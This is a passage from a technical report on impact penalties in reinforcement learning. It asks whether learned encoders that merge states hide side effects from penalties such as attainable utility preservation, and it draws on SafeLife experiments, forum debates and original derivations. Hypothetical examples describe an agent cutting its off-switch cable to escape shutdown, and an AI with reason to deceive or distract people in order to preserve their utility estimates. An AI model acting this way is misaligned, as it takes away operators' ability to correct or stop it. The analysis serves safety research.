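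Comparing the trained encoder with a random projection shows how much of the benefit came from training. The projection's clearest success was in append-spawn, where it removed 48 percent of PPO's side effects. (One sentence in the paper calls its performance on this task extremely poor, which contradicts both that figure and the discussion section.) In append-still-easy, the trained encoder was clearly better. In prune-still-easy, the projection didn't help and the trained encoder helped little.

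An agent that finishes sooner has fewer chances to cause side effects, so episode length affects the comparison. In append-spawn, AUP's episodes were 67 percent as long as PPO's, and its side effects per step were about 58 percent of PPO's. In append-still, AUP's episodes were longer, at about 780 steps against 472, and its side effects per step were about 38 percent of PPO's. These per-step figures were calculated for this report and are rough, because the side-effect score depends on the final board. They suggest that shorter episodes account for part of the append-spawn result but none of the append-still result.

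### Larger codes and more auxiliary rewards

Turner and colleagues then tried codes of 1, 4, 16 and 64 numbers on append-still-easy, and curricula of 8, 16 and 32 levels as well as a new level for every episode. For codes longer than one number, the auxiliary reward was a randomly weighted sum of the numbers. In a separate comparison, they used 1, 2, 4 or 8 auxiliary rewards.

Side effects generally rose with the length of the code, whereas they should have fallen if the penalty worked by keeping track of as much of the board as possible. The Q-networks also learned the rewards from longer codes more slowly, and Turner and colleagues suggest that this left the penalty with poor estimates. With a code of just one number, though, the agent's reward fell as the number of levels grew, and the researchers speculate that a single number can't properly encode so many levels. When every episode used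 a new level, a code of 16 numbers showed potential to reduce side effects considerably without lowering reward.

Increasing the number of auxiliary rewards to four or eight also gave poor results. In the gridworlds, more rewards had reduced side effects, and Turner and colleagues had no explanation for the difference. Raising the final $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

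AUP agents also learned the task faster than PPO agents once the penalty began. One hypothesis is that the penalty acts as a shaping reward, an extra signal that happens to guide the agent towards useful behavior. Another is that destroying a pattern lowers the best achievable return for most rewards, so the damage will show up in almost any single reward. The experiments don't test either hypothesis separately.

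### How far the evidence goes

The results vary a good deal with the levels. Each task had eighteen agents, but they shared only four curricula, and Turner and colleagues observe that AUP's performance seems sensitive to the curriculum. On append-still-easy, AUP had 27.8 percent of PPO's side effects in the main comparison, but just over half in the sweep with the same default settings. The sweep used three curricula and averaged over the last 100 episodes, so differences in levels and averaging may both have contributed.

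Turner and colleagues also evaluated their agents on the levels they had trained on. The sweep partly makes up for this, because AUP had a lower side-effect score than PPO in every configuration, even when each episode used a new level. Turner later summarized the work as showing that AUP scales to complex environments, which is fair if complexity means the size of the state space.

The penalty offers no protection while the components used to compute it are still being learned. Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open problems in negative side effect minimization*, object that an agent has to explore before it has auxiliary Q-values. If it explores in a simulator, the values may not carry over to the real world, and if it explores in the real world, it may do damage before the penalty is in place. In SafeLife, this learning phase lasted 1.1 million steps.

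The encoder was trained only to reconstruct the screen, including the green cells, and its training ended before the agent received any task reward. The random projection did not depend on the reward either, so the experiments with penalized agents don't show which states are merged when the task reward determines which details the representation keeps.

The encoder's input also lacked colour. Turner and colleagues shrank the 350 by 350 pixel, three-channel colour screen by averaging nearby pixels, then converted it to greyscale. A green cell and a cell of another colour may look alike in such an image, so in the prune task, removing a red cell could register much like removing a green one. Nobody has checked whether this explains the weak result on that task.

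Even so, the experiment shows that merging views doesn't always stop a penalty from working. Side effects fell with a one-number code, which can separate only a tiny fraction of the agent's possible views. The agent sees 25 by 25 cells. If each could only be alive or dead, there would be $2^{625}$, or about $10^{188}$, possible views, while a number stored in 32 bits can take about 4 billion values.

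This is probably because the encoder supplied only the auxiliary reward, while the Q-network took the agent's observation as input. As in the corridor with shards, the Q-network's values can reflect damage that the code omits, if that damage affects how much auxiliary reward the agent can collect later. A penalty that also used the code as the Q-network's input would not have this advantage, and Turner and colleagues didn't try one.

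### Later experiments

As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that computes an impact penalty on a task-trained encoder or a modern world model and then checks which side effects the penalty misses. Some later work penalizes side effects without using a learned representation, and some learns the effects of actions in latent space without penalizing them.

The most direct successor in SafeLife, *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright, 2020), belongs to the first group. It trains a second, "safe" agent whose only reward comes from SafeLife's own step-by-step side-effect signal. The main agent is penalized when its action probabilities differ from the safe agent's. The tests used 100 levels outside the training set, and a safe agent trained on one task could, without further training, guide a main agent on another. On the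 prune task with changing patterns, an agent with a direct penalty caused little damage but failed to do the task, while the SARL agents learned it. The method requires someone to define the side effect in advance, so it can't show whether a learned representation would capture a harm that nobody had specified.

Other penalties avoid the encoder in different ways. *Learning to Undo* (2025) keeps a running estimate of how often recent transitions were reversible for each state and action. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the AUP penalty but replace its Q-values with arbitrary scores, such as ratings from language models. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) is closer to the original penalty. It averages the decreases in several imagined Q-functions against a stepwise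 inaction baseline, but it studies altruistic behavior rather than the choice of representation.

World-model research has developed a method very similar to the stepwise baseline. *DWM* (2026) defines the world's own effect as the expected change in the latent state if the agent takes a null action, and attributes the rest of the change to the agent. *Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) runs a simulator twice from the same saved state, once with the agent's action and once with a reference action, and trains a model to predict the difference between the two latent futures. The model's error in predicting latent effects was 28.4 percent lower than that of a control trained on the same data.

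A designer could turn either quantity into a penalty with little extra work, but how well the penalty worked would still depend on whether the encoder keeps information about what the agent might damage. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) reports a related problem with a latent space trained for prediction. The parts of the latent code didn't correspond to the things the actions changed, and treating actions as interventions on those parts made planning worse.

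Evidence from robotics is more encouraging about encoders trained on general images. In *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a linear classifier on the frozen features of a pretrained vision network could recognize states from which a robot can't recover, so the features contained that information. However, visual failure detectors didn't transfer between families of manipulation tasks. Neither these features nor the SafeLife encoder's came from training on the task's reward.

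When SafeLife was introduced in 2019, Wainwright and Eckersley suggested that agents might learn approximate simulations of it and use them to estimate side effects. They cited MuZero as an example of such learning, but MuZero's loss does not require its model to represent a green pattern that doesn't affect the task. *Low impact agency* (2023) called for tests of impact measures in toy worlds where the agent's model is imperfect.

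### A direct test of the blindness

SafeLife could host such a test with a few changes. The design below is an original proposal.

Ordinary green cells are not ideal for this test, because they can block the agent's way and interact with the cells it needs. A reward-trained encoder may therefore have to represent them, just as it had to represent the shards. The test needs a harm that doesn't affect the task, such as a tile that permanently changes colour when the agent steps on it. Crossing the tile would save a few steps compared with going around it. A second set of levels would contain tiles that also collapse and block a route.

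The experimenter would train several encoders on full-colour screens, with the same architecture and code length. One would learn by reconstruction and another by predicting reward and the next latent state. An untrained encoder and the game's true state would serve as reference points. Each encoder would be tested with two AUP agents, one whose Q-network receives the whole screen and one whose Q-network receives only the code.

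Before training any agent, the experimenter would encode pairs of screens that differ only in the condition of a tile, to check whether the reward-trained encoder has merged them. The encoder's loss doesn't force it to merge them, and if it keeps them well apart, the problem may be rarer in practice than the theory allows.

If the encoder does merge the two outcomes, two predictions follow from the earlier analysis. Where the tile only changes colour, the penalty should fail at every $\lambda$, even if the Q-network sees the whole screen. Where the tile also blocks a route, a Q-network that sees the screen may protect it. A Q-network that sees only the code can't protect it at the moment of damage if the encoder merges the outcomes at that point.

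The experiment has to compare agents that earn the same task reward, because an agent that acts less breaks fewer tiles whatever its encoder keeps. It also needs levels the agents haven't trained on and many more than four curricula. To check the shaping hypothesis, another agent would receive penalties of the usual size in shuffled order, so that they no longer correspond to its actions. The agent with the reconstruction encoder has to protect the tile under the same conditions. If it doesn't, a failure with the reward-trained encoder could come from a poorly trained Q-network or a badly chosen $\lambda$.

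## Whether attainable utility preservation avoids the problem

Alex Turner, who introduced AUP, argued that an impact measure should produce the same result however the agent describes the world. If AUP did this, a designer might be able to compute it on a representation that omits the vase. Other researchers disputed the claim. Whether it holds depends on how the description changes, because renaming states is very different from treating several states as one.

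### Comparing chosen features of the world

An older proposal measures changes to the world directly. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, which later papers date to 2017, compare the future if an AI switches on, an event they call $X$, with the future if it never does, $\neg X$. They describe each possible world $w$ by a list $V_w$ of the values of chosen variables, and treat worlds with the same list as equivalent. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any one list:

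$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

Their examples of variables include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They want millions or billions of these, so that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them.

This grouping of worlds is a state abstraction, and the penalty can't detect a change that leaves the world in the same group. Breaking a vase, for example, would have no predictable effect on any of the three variables above. But Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to catch an AI before it made sweeping changes, not to protect vases.

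Armstrong and Levinstein want to ignore meaningless detail, such as whether the atoms of the US president are slightly to the left of where they would otherwise be, so Lindner and colleagues are partly right that the proposal emphasizes a "semantically meaningful" description of the state. But Armstrong and Levinstein also say that the variables don't need precise meanings. The stock exchange variable could be the signal on a particular wire, even though that wire would carry only noise in a world without a stock exchange. Their main requirement is that the variables be numerous and diverse. A reward-trained encoder may not meet this requirement, because its training favors variables that matter to one task.

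Armstrong and Levinstein also came close to describing the encoder problem. Their AI calculates the penalty from its own probability estimates, and they ask what would happen if changing how it pre-processes its inputs could alter the definition of the penalty. In an agent that learns from images, the encoder does this pre-processing.

The same paper contains a forerunner of AUP. The designer takes a large set of utility functions, each scoring possible outcomes, and checks that knowing whether the AI is on makes little difference to the expected score on any of them.

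### Turner's case against world states

In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), Turner takes "bad impact" to mean a decrease in our ability to achieve our goals, and impact in general to mean any change in that ability. Making one paperclip has little impact because it leaves enough energy to do almost anything else, while turning the planet into paperclips has a large impact. We can make both judgments without comparing the positions of particles.

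Turner's formal version of attainable utility preservation (AUP) defines utility functions over histories of actions and observations, without a list of world states. It measures how well the agent could do on each function, given the agent's predictions of what it would observe. Relative reachability, by contrast, needs a sensible representation of world states and a way to measure the distance between them. Turner therefore writes that it "isn't ontology-agnostic" (an ontology is the set of things that a description recognizes, such as vases or particles). He believes that AUP doesn't depend on the representation.

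Turner expects random goals to work because most goals depend on the same means, such as energy, time and staying switched on. Using up these means makes many goals harder to achieve, and gaining more of them makes many goals easier. He calls power a common currency for achieving goals, so a large change in power should show up even in an arbitrary sample of goals. He also proves that an agent can't change how well it can do at its own goal without changing how well it can do at some other goal. He suggests that a single auxiliary goal might be enough, with a utility of 1 for as long as the agent isn't deactivated.

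Turner developed the argument in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019) and added a condition on the ontology. It can't treat everything as a single state, but any ontology that can represent what someone cares about is sufficient. An encoder that drops the vase meets this condition for someone who cares only about the task, but not for the vase's owner.

In a comment on that post, Kaj Sotala suggested that people form concepts by grouping situations that lead to reward in similar ways. For example, if a pile of money is already on the moon, moving it to Alpha Centauri makes no difference to someone who can't reach it in either place. A reward-trained encoder merges situations in much the same way. This grouping causes no trouble for the person because the rewards are their own, whereas the encoder groups situations by the reward for the agent's task.

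Turner's 2018 experiments don't test whether attainable utility preservation is independent of the agent's representation. They used small gridworlds, and each auxiliary goal was an indicator function equal to 1 for one board state and 0 for every other. The penalty was therefore computed from the full state of the board. Turner also wrote that near-term agents would need goals related to the parts of their environment they should be careful with. He conjectured that a robot on a factory floor would move fairly carefully if its auxiliary goals were moderately related to cleaning and stacking pallets.

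### Replies about models and human values

In a comment on Turner's 2019 post (published under the username TurnTrout), John Wentworth objected that utilities are functions of variables in an agent's model of the world, and that these variables may not correspond to anything real. For example, some people believe in ghosts and may care whether the ghosts are happy. If an AI preserves these people's ability to reach a high *expected* utility, they only need to remain able to believe that the ghosts are happy, which rewards deception. If the AI tries to preserve the utility itself, it isn't clear what it should preserve, because there are no ghosts.

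Turner agreed and added another case, in which a person is about to drive off a cliff and will realize it if they keep thinking. The realization would lower their estimate of what they can attain, so an AI that preserves the estimate has a reason to distract them. He conceded that the formal definitions weren't good enough to use as an explicit objective. AUP was meant to avoid this problem by penalizing behavior that leaves people catastrophically disempowered.

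Wentworth was writing about human utilities, but his point also applies to an agent's auxiliary rewards, which can depend only on what its model contains.

Issa Rice raised a different difficulty in the same thread. To measure impact on people's ability to get what they want, an AI seems to need a detailed understanding of human values and of the concepts people use. Matthew Barnett replied that the auxiliary goals may not have to be exactly right. He cited Turner and colleagues' finding that AUP tends to preserve the agent's ability to pursue the correct goal even when that goal isn't in the auxiliary set.

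Barnett's reply works best when the auxiliary goals have different faults, so that some detect side effects that others miss. But goals defined on the same encoder share its omissions.

### Relabeling, refining and merging

Writing out the disagreement for a Markov decision process makes it clearer. The corridor calculations here and the later ones about the agent's power are original to this report.

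Let $\sigma$ be a one-to-one relabeling that gives every state a new name. Suppose the designer carries the transition probabilities and each auxiliary reward over to the new names, so that $\tilde{r}_i(\sigma(s), a) = r_i(s, a)$. Then

$$\tilde{Q}_i(\sigma(s), a) = Q_i(s, a)$$

because every step of the calculation uses the same rewards and probabilities as before. The AUP penalty is unchanged, as Turner's claim requires. But relative reachability also passes this test, since it averages over all the states and their names make no difference.

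AUP can fail the test if the designer doesn't carry the rewards over when the encoder changes. In SafeLife, for example, a different encoder would have produced a different auxiliary reward. Suppose one encoder numbers the corridor's four broken states 1 to 4 and its four intact states 5 to 8, while another gives the broken states the higher numbers. Neither encoder merges any states. As before, let the value of a state be the highest reward the agent can reach and keep, which is 8 before the crossing with either encoder. A careless crossing lowers the value to 4 with the first encoder, for a penalty of 4, but leaves it at 8 with the second, for a penalty of 0.

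Turner's criticism of relative reachability applies when the state description becomes more detailed. Suppose the state also records which of nine directions an intact vase faces, and the agent can turn the vase. The description then has 36 intact states and 4 broken ones. The undiscounted penalty for a careless crossing rises from 4/8 = 0.5 to 36/40 = 0.9, although the damage is the same. Under attainable utility preservation, an auxiliary reward for an intact vase still gives a penalty of 10.

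The penalty from a fixed goal stays the same under a finer description. Relative reachability can have this property too if the designer fixes its targets as groups of states, such as all the states in which the vase is intact. Random auxiliary rewards don't have it. If the designer draws a new reward for each of the 40 states, the probability that one reward misses the breakage falls from 1/2 to 1/10.

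Merging causes a more serious problem. Suppose an auxiliary reward is 1 in (3, intact) and 0 in (3, broken), and the encoder maps both states to square 3. Carrying the reward over would require

$$\tilde{r}(3) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde{r}(3) = 0$$

which is impossible. Whatever number the designer picks, the goal is no longer the original one. In the extreme case, an encoder with a single latent state makes every penalty zero. A measure that gave the same answer under every possible description would therefore have to be zero everywhere.

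Turner's formal proposal distinguishes the two outcomes if the camera shows the vase, because its utilities can depend on the full history of observations. But the agent has to predict what the camera would show, and a model trained only to predict reward and its own next latent state may not be able to. AUP doesn't need an explicit world state, but it still needs a model that preserves the difference between the outcomes.

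### Two purposes of an impact measure

A discussion under Victoria Krakovna's post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020) narrowed the disagreement. Armstrong commented that one of her examples, in which a car might hit a pedestrian, illustrated the need for more semantic structure, meaning information about what things are and why they matter. He contrasted a pedestrian going from alive to dead, which is bad, with a pigeon going from the road into the air, which is fine.

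Krakovna disagreed about the example, arguing that relative reachability and attainable utility should both penalize hitting the pedestrian more than startling the pigeon because it removes more options. Koen Holtman then asked about an agent that has to drive over one human, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. He doubted that a penalty on lost options could reproduce how people weigh those lives.

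Turner replied that impact measures have at least two purposes. The first is to stop an advanced AI from seeking power with catastrophic results, and the second is to penalize undesirable side effects such as breaking vases or running over cats. He thought that a clean solution to the first, if one exists, wouldn't need semantic structure. He cited the SafeLife results as evidence that AUP could achieve much of the second without it, but thought a full solution would need semantic structure for two kinds of effect. Some effects depend on human values, such as the difference between harming pigeons and harming cats. Others are too far from the agent to reduce its own options. If the agent breaks vases on the other side of the planet, he wrote, "They'll never show up in optimal value calculations."

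This last concession applies even if the agent knows the true state. Suppose the agent can smash a distant vase by remote command, and an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent stands next to the intact vase. If the vase is 5,000 steps away and the discount is 0.996, the agent could attain a return of only $0.996^{5000} \times 250$, or about 0.0000005, so destroying the vase barely changes the penalty. If the goal instead gave a reward of 1 per step while the vase is intact, wherever the agent is, destroying the vase would reduce the attainable return by about 250. But the designer has to know about the vase to write that goal, and the agent has to represent a vase it may never see to evaluate it.

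Krakovna said she would like to use as little semantic structure as possible but agreed that impact measures were unlikely to work without any. She thought it plausible that agents could learn the necessary structure without human input, for example by observing how people have arranged the world.

Holtman also questioned whether the first purpose needs so little structure. In his view, seeking power becomes catastrophic when two or more parties with different goals compete in the same environment, so a model has to include at least two parties. Turner thought that a minimal design would only have to keep the AI from gaining much power itself. Such a design would not stop the AI from taking power from someone else without gaining any. If a robot locks a door to which only it has a key, it can still go everywhere it could before, but the people on the other side can no longer get through.

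### Whether the agent's own power stays visible

A reward-trained representation seems better suited to Turner's first purpose than to his second. If gaining power would help the agent earn more task reward, then the best achievable return $V^*$ is higher with the power than without it. Under ideal training, the encoder preserves optimal values, so it must distinguish those two states and therefore record any gain in power that would help the agent with its task.

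Suppose the corridor contains a cable connecting the agent to its off-switch instead of the vase, and a careless crossing cuts the cable. While the cable is intact, there is a 10 percent chance on each step that an operator switches the agent off before it can act. In square 3, the agent's $V^*$ is then 1 if the cable is cut and 0.9 if it is intact, so the encoder has to distinguish the two states.

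A penalty can now use that difference. The only auxiliary reward here is the task reward itself, a special case Turner proposed. In square 2 with the cable intact, $V^*$ is $0.9 \times 0.99 = 0.891$. If the operator doesn't interrupt the crossing, the deviation is $1 - 0.891 = 0.109$ for a careless crossing and $0.9 - 0.891 = 0.009$ for a careful one. Without a penalty, the careless crossing is better by $0.99 - (0.99 \times 0.9 - 0.1) = 0.199$, so if the penalty applies once, at the crossing, a $\beta$ above about 2 protects the cable.

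But suppose nobody ever switches the agent off during the task. The cable then has no effect on reward or movement, and the encoder may drop it just as it dropped the vase. If it does, the careless crossing saves 0.1 and disables the off-switch without increasing a penalty computed on the code. The agent gains the ability to avoid being shut down as a side effect of this crossing, without seeking power, and that ability could matter if someone later gives it another task.

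Training can also leave gains in power out of the representation. If operators can use the off-switch but never do so in the training data, recording the cable does not lower the encoder's loss. The encoder can also omit a resource that yields reward only in the distant future, because the resource has almost no effect on the training targets. With a discount of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 1,000 steps is worth about 0.00004 now.

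Even when the encoder records a gain in power, the task's value function may understate it. An agent might obtain the keys to a whole building because one door saves it a step on the way to a reward of 1. Its attainable return on the task would rise by only about 0.01, even though the keys would help with many other goals. Random auxiliary goals are meant to measure this wider usefulness, but they can do so only if the agent's model still includes the other rooms.

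### Later changes of view

Turner became less confident in the approach he proposed in his 2018 post. He no longer endorses grading impact measures by the list of criteria that included independence from the representation. A reviewer for a "Best of LessWrong 2018" collection gave *Towards a New Impact Measure* a negative review on balance and regarded Turner's own review as negative too. The reviewer also credited Turner's work with taking impact measures far beyond what had seemed possible.

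In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Turner said that maximizing an objective seemed an "unnatural or improper frame" for getting the properties people want from a transformative AI. In his online summary of the SafeLife paper he wrote with colleagues, he said he was somewhat pessimistic about applying impact penalties directly to artificial general intelligence. In a note added later, he rejected the original text's assumption that reward functions specify an agent's goals. He now thinks reward often acts more like a learning rate for each piece of training data, determining how strongly an experience changes the network.

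This view weakens any prediction that a trained agent will search for every gap in its penalty. An agent that never tries the careless crossing during training may never learn to prefer it. But if it tries both crossings, a penalty computed on merged states gives it no reason to prefer the careful one.

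## What a representation must preserve

An auxiliary goal detects damage only if the latent state still determines how well the agent could do at that goal. So the encoder must preserve every value the penalty compares. The penalty formulas of Krakovna and colleagues determine how much error is tolerable and which states an encoder may safely merge. The derivations are original to this report, except for one proposition by Turner and colleagues.

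### From value errors to penalty errors

Relative reachability and attainable utility are both weighted sums of value differences. Suppose the designer can estimate each value $V_x$ from the latent state, and is never off by more than $\varepsilon$ in any state that the agent or the baseline might reach:

$$\big|\hat{V}_x(\phi(s)) - V_x(s)\big| \le \varepsilon$$

In the worst case one estimate is too high by $\varepsilon$ and the other too low by $\varepsilon$, so their difference is off by $2\varepsilon$. Counting only decreases, or counting all changes, doesn't enlarge that error, because $\max(d, 0)$ and $|d|$ never change by more than $d$ does. The weights sum to one, so averaging doesn't enlarge the error either. Therefore

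$$\big|\hat{d} - d\big| \le 2\varepsilon$$

The same argument works for Q-values, and for inaction rollouts if a simulator runs the true states forward before the designer encodes them. It needs changes for the original version of AUP, which divides by Scale, because Scale is then an estimate too.

In the vase corridor, undiscounted relative reachability assigns a penalty of 0.5 to the careless crossing and 0 to the careful one. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the estimates are at least 0.4 and at most 0.1, so they differ by at least 0.3. If the penalty applies once, at the crossing, any $\beta$ above 1/3 makes the agent cross carefully. With exact values, the threshold was 0.2. The estimation error also creates an upper limit on $\beta$, because the scaled penalty for the careful crossing can reach $0.1\beta$, and above a $\beta$ of about 8.9 the agent might never set out. Once $\varepsilon$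 reaches 0.125, the two estimates could be equal, so no $\beta$ guarantees a careful crossing.

But $\varepsilon$ is a maximum over states, while a training curve usually shows an average over the states that the agent visited. If few of those contained a broken vase, the average can look excellent even when the values in broken-vase states are badly wrong.

### Why merging forces an error

The bound also works in reverse. Suppose an encoder merges $s$ and $s'$, and the true penalty for being in $s$ when the baseline is $s'$ is $d$. The estimated values are identical in both states, so the estimated penalty is 0 and its error is $d$. But the error can't exceed $2\varepsilon$, so

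$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{d}{2}$$

At least one value estimate must therefore be wrong by $d/2$ or more. A larger value network or more training data doesn't help, because the two states still give the network the same input.

For (3, intact) and (3, broken), $d$ is 0.5, so some reachability estimate is off by at least 0.25. The actual errors are larger but affect only half of the targets, the four with an intact vase. Each of these has a reachability of 1 from (3, intact) and 0 from (3, broken), so the best single estimate is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 in both cases. The four targets with a broken vase are reachable from either state, so their estimates can be exact.

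### Which states a penalty allows an encoder to merge

Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0 gives the merges that leave the penalty unchanged. Under discounted relative reachability over all states, no such merges exist. A state $x$ has reachability 1 from itself. From any other state, the agent needs at least one step to reach $x$, so the reachability of $x$ is at most $\gamma_r$. If an encoder merges $x$ with another state, the reachability of $x$ computed from the merged state must be wrong for at least one of them.

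The undiscounted form is more permissive. It allows an encoder to merge $x$ and $y$ exactly when the agent can get from each to the other with certainty:

- If merging loses nothing, the reachability of $x$ has to be the same from both states. It is 1 from $x$, so it must also be 1 from $y$. The same reasoning with $y$ as the target gives the other direction.
- If the agent can certainly get from $y$ to $x$, then it can reach any third state from $y$ at least as reliably as from $x$, by going to $x$ first. The reverse also holds, so every reachability is equal.

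In the vase corridor, this leaves two groups of states, one with the vase intact and one with it broken. The agent can move between all four squares within either group, but it can't get from broken back to intact. The task only requires distinguishing the four squares, not the condition of the vase.

| What the values have to support | Smallest number of latent states in the corridor |
|---|---|
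| The task reward | 4, one per square |
| Undiscounted relative reachability | 2, intact and broken |
| AUP with one auxiliary reward for an intact vase | 2, intact and broken |
| The task and either of those penalties | 8 |
| Discounted relative reachability | 8 |

The reward-trained encoder from the first section keeps exactly the information that the undiscounted penalty does not need. But the policy and the penalty can use separate encoders, and one that records only whether the vase is intact is enough to compute the penalty. A policy that receives only the square could still learn to cross carefully, because every episode starts with an intact vase and the careless crossing from square 2 reliably incurs a penalty of $0.5\beta$.

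Mutual reachability is a demanding rule outside toy worlds. If the state includes a clock, the agent can never return to an earlier state, so the rule forbids all merging. The designer could choose targets that ignore the clock, but that means deciding again which changes count.

The ban on merging under discounting is less severe than it looks, because most violations are cheap. Turner and colleagues prove a bound that shows how cheap in the appendix to their SafeLife paper. Take any reward function that gives each state a number between 0 and 1. If the agent can certainly get from $s$ to $s'$ within $k$ steps, and back within $k$ steps, then

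$$\big|V_R(s) - V_R(s')\big| \le \frac{1 - \gamma^k}{1 - \gamma}$$

An agent in $s$ can always go to $s'$ and continue from there, so it loses at most $k$ steps of reward. Turner and colleagues use this bound to show that AUP only lightly penalizes actions that are easy to reverse. The bound works equally well as a rule for merging states.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, values run from 0 to 100. With the vase intact, the squares are at most three steps apart, so their values differ by at most 2.97 under any such reward. If an encoder merged all four squares, the midpoint between their highest and lowest values would estimate each value to within 1.49, and a penalty calculated from those estimates would be off by at most 2.97. If it merged the intact and broken states instead, the error could be far larger. An auxiliary reward of 1 per step for an intact vase gives a value of 100 in the intact state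 and 0 in the broken state, so a shared estimate would be off by at least 50 for at least one of them.

If we rescale values to run from 0 to 1, the bound becomes $1 - \gamma^k$, which shrinks to 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the limit that gives the undiscounted rule.

### Representations that give values for many rewards

The penalty needs more values than the task does, so one remedy is to train for the extra values too. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that designers should treat two models as different only if they give different results for the policies and functions the designers will actually use. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) counts it as an advantage that such models can leave out whatever is unrelated to the task. But a designer who adds an impact penalty is using the model with more functions, and the training set of functions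 should include them.

For AUP, the additions are each auxiliary value $V_x$ and policies that take each available action, including the no-op. A model that is value equivalent for this larger set predicts the right average of $V_x$ after every action, so it gives the right Q-values once the auxiliary rewards are known. An earlier section described a model that keeps all eight corridor states but predicts that no crossing breaks the vase. Adding just one function, the value of an intact vase, rules that model out because, with a discount of 0.9, it predicts a value of 10 after a careless crossing when the true value is 0. Eight linearly independent functions would determine every transition probability in the corridor.

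This still requires a list of auxiliary goals before training. Successor features loosen that requirement. Suppose each reward is a weighted sum of state features. A policy's successor features are the expected discounted totals of those features, and applying the same weights to these totals gives the policy's value. If "the vase is intact" is among the features, someone can add a goal about the vase later without new training. But successor features built on a latent state that omits the vase will omit it too, and each set describes only one policy, whereas AUP needs the best policy for each goal.

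*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) aims directly at the best policies, using a forward-backward representation made of two learned functions. The forward function $F$ summarizes where the agent will go from a state and action, and the backward function $B$ summarizes the ways of reaching a state and action. Their inner product is large when the state given to $B$ is reachable from the state given to $F$, so it is close to the measure that relative reachability needs for every pair of states.

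To find the values for a new reward $r$, the designer first averages $B$ weighted by the reward, over a fixed reference distribution $\rho$ of states and actions:

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[B(s_f, a_f)\, r(s_f, a_f)\big]$$

The estimated Q-value is then $F(s, a, z_r)^\top z_r$, and the agent picks the action with the highest one. Up to a constant factor, an AUP penalty would be

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{i} \Big| \big(F(s, a, z_i) - F(s, \varnothing, z_i)\big)^\top z_i \Big|$$

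where $z_i$ is the vector for the $i$-th auxiliary reward. In SafeLife, each auxiliary reward took a Q-network a million steps to learn. Here one round of training would serve all of them.

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that exact forward-backward vectors need at least as many entries as there are state-action pairs. The table of discounted future visits has one row for each present pair and one column for each future pair, and its rows are linearly independent. Vectors with $n$ entries represent this table as a product of two matrices with rank at most $n$, so they can't reproduce it if $n$ is smaller than the number of pairs. With shorter vectors, the error in the optimal Q-values can be arbitrarily large for some reward functions. For continuous states and actions, no finite length is enough.

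The vase corridor has 24 state-action pairs, so vectors that give every value exactly through an inner product need 24 entries, although eight distinct codes are enough to tell the states apart. In practice, designers use much shorter vectors, and the $2\varepsilon$ bound applies only to rewards that these vectors approximate well. Whether that includes a reward about a particular vase has to be checked case by case.

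Training is also difficult because the representation determines the policies, and the policies determine what the representation should be. Zheng and colleagues therefore couldn't use the standard argument to show that training converges. Their simpler version learns to predict future visits only for the policy that collected the data. In small test problems it converged with errors about 100,000 times smaller, and over ten control domains it improved performance on new rewards by 24 percent on average without further training. But using its value estimates directly in a penalty would change what the penalty measures. If the data came from a policy that is careless around vases, the vase would probably have broken soon anyway under that policy, so the penalty for breaking it now would be small.

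### Learning from the agent's own actions

Inverse dynamics trains the encoder by predicting the agent's actions and needs no list of rewards. The version by Ivashkov and colleagues compares only adjacent steps, so its encoder can still leave the vase out of the representation if the agent can't cross without breaking it.

Comparing states further apart solves that particular problem. Suppose a network predicts the agent's first action from states two steps apart, and the agent starts in (2, intact) and ends in square 2 again. If the vase is now broken, the first action must have been a crossing. With a code that omits the vase, the network cannot distinguish a crossing from waiting or stepping back to square 1, so it predicts better with a code that includes the vase. Longer intervals can likewise capture a vase breaking three steps after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt.

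In *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) use this kind of multi-step prediction to recover the part of the world that the agent can control. When they tested it on a robot arm, an encoder trained on single steps merged three distant arm positions (centre-left, centre and centre-right), as their theory predicted, while the multi-step version separated every state.

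Theoretical guarantees of this kind, including those in related work by Yonathan Efroni and colleagues, rest on strong assumptions. Ivashkov and colleagues list the assumptions behind the 2022 method: finitely many controllable states, deterministic transitions between them, a limit on the number of steps needed to get from any of these states to any other, and a prediction horizon that matches this limit. The proof also assumes that the data-collecting policy keeps visiting all these states in the long run.

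A breakable vase violates the last assumption and the one about distance. No number of steps leads from broken back to intact, and a policy that ever breaks the vase spends all its time from then on with it broken. So the guarantee excludes irreversible side effects, which are the most important ones for an impact penalty to detect. The method may still work on them, especially if someone replaces the vase between episodes, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

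Evidence is mixed on how well inverse encoders preserve information about objects that an agent moves. Ivashkov and colleagues compared their one-step inverse encoder with an encoder trained with the spreading term from *LeWorldModel*, measuring how well a linear readout could recover physical quantities from each ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect). When the agent pushed a block across a plane, the inverse encoder was better on the agent's own position (0.993 against 0.954) but clearly worse on the block's orientation (0.664 against 0.931). A more flexible readout narrowed the orientation gap to 0.882 against 0.987. In a 3D task with a robot gripper, the inverse encoder was slightly better on the cube's position. Ivashkov and colleagues warn that action-aligned training may discard information that later tasks need, though they consider this "a feature rather than a bug".

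### How predictive training can lose unstable modes

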